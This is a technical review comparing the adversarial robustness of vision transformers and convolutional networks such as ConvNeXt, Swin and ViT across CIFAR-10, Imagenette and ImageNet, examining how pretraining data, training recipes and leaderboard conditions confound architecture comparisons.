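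MixUp and CutMix helped ViT-B on CIFAR-10, separately or together, but RandAugment hurt it. Doubling training to 80 epochs didn't help ViT-B or Swin-B and may have made them slightly less robust.

Mo and colleagues compared Swin-T with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size. Both had the same pretraining data and apparently the same optimizer, schedule and attack, but ResNet-50 was trained without clipping, MixUp or CutMix. ResNet-50 beat Swin-T by 49.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10, while Swin-T won by 71.8% to 61.0% on Imagenette. MixUp and CutMix probably explain little of Swin-T's lead on Imagenette, because they added only about half a point to Swin-B on that dataset.

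Mo and colleagues read the Imagenette result as a sign of transformers' potential on larger images. But DeiT-S was much closer to ResNet-50, trailing it by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and leading by 2.4 on Imagenette. The version of Imagenette they used has only 500 validation images, 50 per class from ImageNet's own validation set, so the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points. Swin's lead is too large for sampling error to explain, but it doesn't hold for transformers in general.

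### Why small images and datasets change the ranking

The standard 16×16 patches would divide a CIFAR-10 image into only four pieces. Shao et al. and Mo et al. both shrank ViT-B's patches to 4×4, which gives 64 pieces but requires resizing weights pretrained on much larger patches. Mo et al. suspect that Swin performs poorly on CIFAR-10 because its design suits high-resolution images with objects at several scales.

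Imagenette shows that resolution is only part of the problem. Its images are the usual ImageNet size, but there are only about one hundredth as many. Liu, Tang and colleagues mention no pretraining, and their ViT's 80.5% clean accuracy on Imagenette after ordinary training suggests they used none. The table compares their AutoAttack results with those of Mo and colleagues.

| Dataset | Study | Pretraining | ResNet (%) | ViT (%) |
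|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Liu, Tang and colleagues | Apparently none | 45.4 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mo and colleagues | ImageNet-1k | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| Imagenette | Liu, Tang and colleagues | Apparently none | 54.3 | 36.5 |
| Imagenette | Mo and colleagues | ImageNet-1k | 61.0 | 63.4 |

The ViT is DeiT-S or a network of the same size, except in the first row, where it has 9.8 million parameters. Without pretraining, the ViT trails ResNet on both datasets, and the gap is wider on Imagenette even though its images are larger. With pretraining, the two networks are close on both datasets. Pretraining is the most likely reason the results differ, because it had a large effect in Mo and colleagues' own test, but the studies also differ in optimizer, augmentation and training length. Pretrained networks have a further advantage on Imagenette because they have already learned its ten classes.

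With enough training images, transformers can outperform convolutional networks without pretraining. When Liu, Tang and colleagues trained on full ImageNet, ViT beat ResNet-101 under the attack used in training, 28.1% to 25.2%. In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022), Wu, Gu and colleagues also found that ViTs beat ResNets on ImageNet with single-step adversarial training. In both studies the ResNets lacked the improvements that made convolutional networks competitive on ImageNet, such as GELU or the ConvNeXt design.

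Convolutional networks have also had years of tuning on CIFAR-10, and training both architectures the same way discards most of it. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) reports 57.4% under AutoAttack for WideResNet-34-10, using a training method developed on that dataset. The WideResNet that Liu, Tang and colleagues trained, also a large network, reached 44.1%. TRADES alone raised it to 52.7%. That study's ranking under the trained attack therefore probably understates what convolutional networks can do on CIFAR-10.

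Transformers can approach the tuned figure if they first train adversarially on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned two networks pretrained this way, XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, on CIFAR-10. The transformer reached 56.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 and the convolutional network 56.0%. On CIFAR-100, they reached 32.2% and 32.3%. The robustness gap seen in training from random weights had disappeared, although ConvNeXt-T had higher clean accuracy on both datasets.

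### Findings that did not carry over to ImageNet

Singh and colleagues tested some of Mo and colleagues' conclusions on ImageNet and say that not all of them generalize. The clearest case is training length. Going from 50 to 300 epochs with heavy augmentation made every design they tried more robust, by 2 to 6 points. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so a network takes longer to learn what it can from them. Augmentation may also matter, because it keeps varying the images over a long run.

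The warning against RandAugment didn't hold generally either, because heavy augmentation that included it helped ConvNeXt-T and didn't hurt ViT-S. Pretraining helped on ImageNet but wasn't necessary.

SGD had no strong advantage over AdamW outside CIFAR-10. With the best schedule for each optimizer, SGD beat AdamW by 2.3 points for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, but by 0.2 points on Imagenette, a difference of one image. On ImageNet, most of the strongest transformers used AdamW.

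Swin's large lead over ResNets on Imagenette also nearly disappeared on ImageNet. Mo and colleagues report 38.6% for Swin-B and 38.1% for a WideResNet-50-2 from a public leaderboard. They trained Swin-B with two additions of their own, which randomly block some attention gradients and mask some perturbations early in training. Without these, Swin-B scored 37.9%, just below the convolutional network. But they trained it for only ten epochs to save time, and the Swin-B in ARES-Bench, trained for 300, scored far higher.

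## Pretraining data and scale

Many vision transformers start from weights trained on far more images than ImageNet-1k contains. If the convolutional network in a comparison wasn't trained on the same data, the benefit of the data can look like a benefit of self-attention. Few studies have given both kinds of network the same extra data before adversarial training. The largest, from 2025, ranks a ConvNeXt first, but mainly because ViT did badly. A Swin transformer of the same size, pretrained on the same data, did about as well as the ConvNeXt.

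### How data can pass for architecture

ARES-Bench shows how large the effect can be, though for images that no attacker has altered. Liu and colleagues averaged each network's scores over ten test sets, including sketches, corrupted images and photographs from unusual viewpoints. The networks below had ordinary training, either on ImageNet-1k alone or with pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k.

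| Network | ImageNet-1k only (average score) | With ImageNet-21k pretraining (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| ViT-L | 35.4 | 57.4 |

ConvNeXt-L leads ViT-L by 15.6 points when both are trained only on ImageNet-1k, and the two are level when both are pretrained on the larger dataset. Comparing the pretrained ViT-L with the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet-1k would put the transformer 6.4 points ahead. Some early attack studies had this kind of imbalance in training data. Subtracting a fixed number of points for the extra data wouldn't correct it, because pretraining added 22.0 points to ViT-L and 6.4 to ConvNeXt-L.

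Pretraining objectives also differ. Supervised pretraining teaches a network to predict class labels, while contrastive pretraining, as in CLIP, teaches it to match images with captions. The objective and the amount of data tend to change together. Of the 36 models listed in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the nine supervised ones learned from 1.2 or 14 million images, and the sixteen contrastive ones from at least 400 million. Comparing a supervised ConvNeXt with a CLIP transformer therefore usually means changing the data and the objective along with the architecture.

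In a controlled test, both networks should have the same pretraining dataset and objective and be similar in size. Ideally, pretraining length and augmentation would match too, but studies that start from public checkpoints can rarely arrange that. It also matters whether the extra images are used only in ordinary pretraining or in adversarial training as well, because in the first case the network never trains on attacked versions of them.

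### Larger pretraining before adversarial training on ImageNet

Ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-1k made Singh and colleagues' networks considerably more robust after adversarial training. Starting from ImageNet-21k weights instead brought no additional benefit, which is a little surprising because such weights usually give higher clean accuracy. One possible reason is that the adversarial stage still used only ImageNet-1k, so the networks had no extra images to learn robustness from.

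Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in ARES-Bench with three kinds of pretraining. One of them, SimMIM, hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in.

| Network | Starting weights | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6 | 57.3 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21k, supervised | 77.5 | 57.4 |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7 | 49.7 |
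| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0 | 42.8 |

Starting from ImageNet-21k weights made no difference to Swin-B's final robustness, but it sped up training. By epoch 100, the pretrained Swin-B was about as robust as the randomly initialized one was after 300 epochs. In a study with a short training schedule, a pretrained network could therefore look more robust than one trained from random weights, even if longer training would remove most of the gap.

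Starting from CLIP weights lowered ViT-B's robust accuracy by 6.9 points, about three standard errors with 1,000 test images. Liu and colleagues think adversarial training has to largely rebuild the CLIP image encoder, which was trained on images paired with text.

These starting weights were tested only on transformers, so the results don't show whether ConvNeXt would respond the same way. The effect of pretraining did vary by architecture in networks without adversarial training, where ImageNet-21k pretraining made ViT and ConvNeXt more resistant to AutoAttack but made Swin less resistant.

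Pretraining may also have affected the largest pair in ARES-Bench, in which Swin-L led ConvNeXt-L by 2.2 points. Liu and colleagues write that ImageNet-21k weights let them reach state-of-the-art robustness with a larger network and a manageable amount of computation. Swin-L was their most robust network, and they list no version of it with ordinary training on ImageNet-1k alone, so it probably started from those weights. They don't say whether ConvNeXt-L did too. The Swin-B result suggests that any advantage from those weights would be small.

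### Forty pretrained networks on six small datasets

Public checkpoints let researchers compare the two families after the same kind of pretraining. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), Heuillet and colleagues adversarially trained 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets. Five contain natural images (mixed objects, aircraft, flowers, pets and cars), and the sixth contains satellite images of land use. The training sets contain 1,020 to 6,922 images.

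They trained every network with both standard adversarial training and TRADES, which minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image, CE is the classification loss on the clean image, and KL measures how far the outputs on the two images differ. They set $\beta$ to 1. Both methods used ten APGD steps at 4/255.

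The main experiment used AdamW and light augmentation to update all the weights for 50 epochs. An automated search chose the learning rates, weight decay and schedule, with 140 minutes of computation for each configuration. The recipes were therefore tuned separately but with equal effort, which few of the ImageNet studies managed.

The tests covered clean images, common corruptions and AutoAttack's attacks under $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ limits. The description suggests that each image was tested with only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, in rotation, so the scores may be higher than the usual procedure would give. Each combination of network and loss has 30 accuracies, one for each of the five kinds of test on each of six datasets. Heuillet and colleagues ranked the 80 combinations by the sum of these accuracies and by a Borda score, which gives a combination points for each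 other combination it beats on each test. The percentages below are averages of the 30 accuracies.

ConvNeXt-B came first on both measures, at 66.0%, after supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k) and training with TRADES. The top ten by Borda score were six versions of ConvNeXt-B, two of the hybrid CoAtNet-2, and the transformers EVA02-B and Swin-B. All ten used TRADES, and eight used pretraining data beyond ImageNet-1k. A convolutional network also came first on each of the six datasets. Heuillet and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often perform best.

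### How well the families matched

The next table counts the pretrained networks in each family, with the number that had seen more than ImageNet-1k in parentheses.

| Size | Convolutional | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5–10 million parameters | 3 (0) | 1 (0) | 3 (0) |
| Medium, 25–30 million | 6 (2) | 7 (3) | 1 (0) |
| Large, 80–90 million | 7 (5) | 10 (6) | 2 (2) |

The extra data was spread fairly evenly between convolutional networks and transformers. However, all seven large convolutional networks are versions of ConvNeXt-B, and eight of the ten large transformers are versions of ViT-B, so comparing averages for the two groups mostly compares those two designs.

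There is less evidence on hybrids. Both large hybrids are CoAtNet-2 models pretrained on ImageNet-12k, and no convolutional network or transformer in the study had the same pretraining. Heuillet and colleagues recommend hybrids at small sizes because CoaT and EdgeNeXt did well, but MobileViT, the third small hybrid, finished 74th and 76th out of 80. The paper lists EdgeNeXt as convolutional in its overview and as a hybrid in its rankings, and the table above follows the rankings.

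They also report that hybrids generalize most consistently, because a hybrid that ranked high on one kind of perturbation tended to rank high on the others. The average correlation was 0.87 for hybrids, 0.82 for transformers and 0.74 for convolutional networks. A high correlation doesn't mean high robustness, and it can also arise because a small group contains some very good networks and some very bad ones, as the hybrids did.

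The same ranking tables contain five pairs of ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B models with matching pretraining data and objectives. These pairs are more informative than the family averages.

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B, TRADES (%) | ViT-B, TRADES (%) | ConvNeXt-B, standard (%) | ViT-B, standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, supervised | 54.7 | 41.7 | 48.0 | 37.7 |
| ImageNet-22k, supervised | 66.0 | 30.7 | 53.3 | 29.1 |
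| ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet-1k | 56.7 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 25.0 |
| CLIP on two billion captioned images | 64.7 | 42.8 | 51.4 | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet-1k | 55.4 | 30.9 | 45.9 | 25.8 |

ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B in every comparison, by 10 to 35 points, so a difference in pretraining data can't explain its lead. It doesn't have the same lead over Swin-B, another transformer. Pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k, Swin-B averaged 60.2% with TRADES and 55.9% with the standard loss, 3.5 and 5.5 points above the ConvNeXt-B with the same pretraining. ConvNeXt-B is very slightly ahead by Borda score with both losses, so the two are about level, as they were in ARES-Bench.

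Swin-B had only this one kind of pretraining, so its rank against ConvNeXt-B depends on which ConvNeXt-B checkpoint is used. With TRADES, Swin-B scores 5.4 points higher than the ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-1k and 5.8 points lower than the one pretrained only on ImageNet-22k.

With standard adversarial training, ViT-B scored 9 points lower when it started from CLIP weights than from supervised ImageNet-1k weights, while ConvNeXt-B scored 3 points higher. The ViT-B result fits the drop in ARES-Bench.

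### Signs that the ViTs trained badly

Some of the ViT results are hard to explain by architecture. With TRADES, supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k instead of ImageNet-1k lowered ViT-B's score by 11 points but raised ConvNeXt-B's by 11. DeiT-T scored 37.6%, while DeiT-S, a much larger version of the same model, scored 22.9%. With the standard loss, ViT-S pretrained on ImageNet-1k averaged only 9.1%. That average includes clean images, so the model had barely learned the new classes.

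The search for settings may be partly responsible. It scored each setting on a quarter of the validation images, which was only 63 images for the land-use dataset. It also didn't include gradient clipping, which ViT-B and DeiT-S needed in Mo and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, or a gradual increase in the perturbation budget. In separate work, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues found that a constant budget can keep ordinary pretrained networks from learning a new task.

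The medium-sized networks support this explanation. After ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-1k, ConvNeXt-T beat DeiT-S by 52.0% to 22.9% with TRADES. When both started from weights that Singh and colleagues had already trained adversarially, ConvNeXt-T led by only 49.0% to 44.0%. With the standard loss, DeiT-S was slightly ahead, 37.2% to 35.4%. But even with adversarial pretraining, ViT-B scored lower than the much smaller DeiT-S, so the explanation is incomplete.

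ResNet-50 did not consistently beat the ordinary ViTs. With ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-1k, it averaged 29.6% with TRADES, compared with 22.9% for DeiT-S, but 26.3% with the standard loss, compared with 28.0%. ConvNeXt-T beat both networks by about 20 points or more, so the study's result for "convolutional networks" applies to ConvNeXt specifically.

Less training also changed the ranking. When Heuillet and colleagues updated all the weights for only five epochs, adversarially pretrained versions of ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 took the first four places by Borda score. When they trained only the final linear layer, the adversarially pretrained DeiT-S took the first two places. A practitioner with a small dataset and enough computing time has good reason to try ConvNeXt-B first, since it worked well without special settings. The evidence that ViT couldn't match it with better settings is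 much weaker.

### Larger networks and leaderboards

Heuillet and colleagues tested networks of up to about 90 million parameters. They suggest that transformers may show their full potential only at larger sizes, citing *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). A high score for a very large transformer shows that transformers benefit from scale, but not that convolutional networks would benefit less. To compare the two, someone would have to adversarially train a convolutional network of the same size on the same data, with the same amount of computation.

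The same problem affects leaderboards such as RobustBench, which rank models regardless of how much data, computation or tuning each one received. Singh and colleagues compiled a similar ranking in 2023, using the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench selects. It contains three results for a standard ViT-B under AutoAttack at 4/255. One group's model scored 43.0% after 90 epochs of training, Singh and colleagues' own model scored 50.0% after 50 epochs starting from pretrained weights, and a third group's scored 53.5% after 300 epochs. The 43.0% is lower than the 44.0% scored by a ViT-S with a quarter of the parameters. The 53.5% was the best published result before that year's new models.

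Even smaller choices can change which models rank highest. The ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem led Swin-B by only six images out of 5,000. Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels added 1.2 points for a slightly less robust version of that ConvNeXt-B.

A leaderboard also reflects which designs researchers have recently worked on. Liu and colleagues compared their results with XCiT-L, a RobustBench entry at 49.6% that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained with their light recipe. Swin-L, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, both beat it by more than 10 points. Readers can still use a leaderboard to look for matched pairs if they check each entry's size, data, epochs and training attack.
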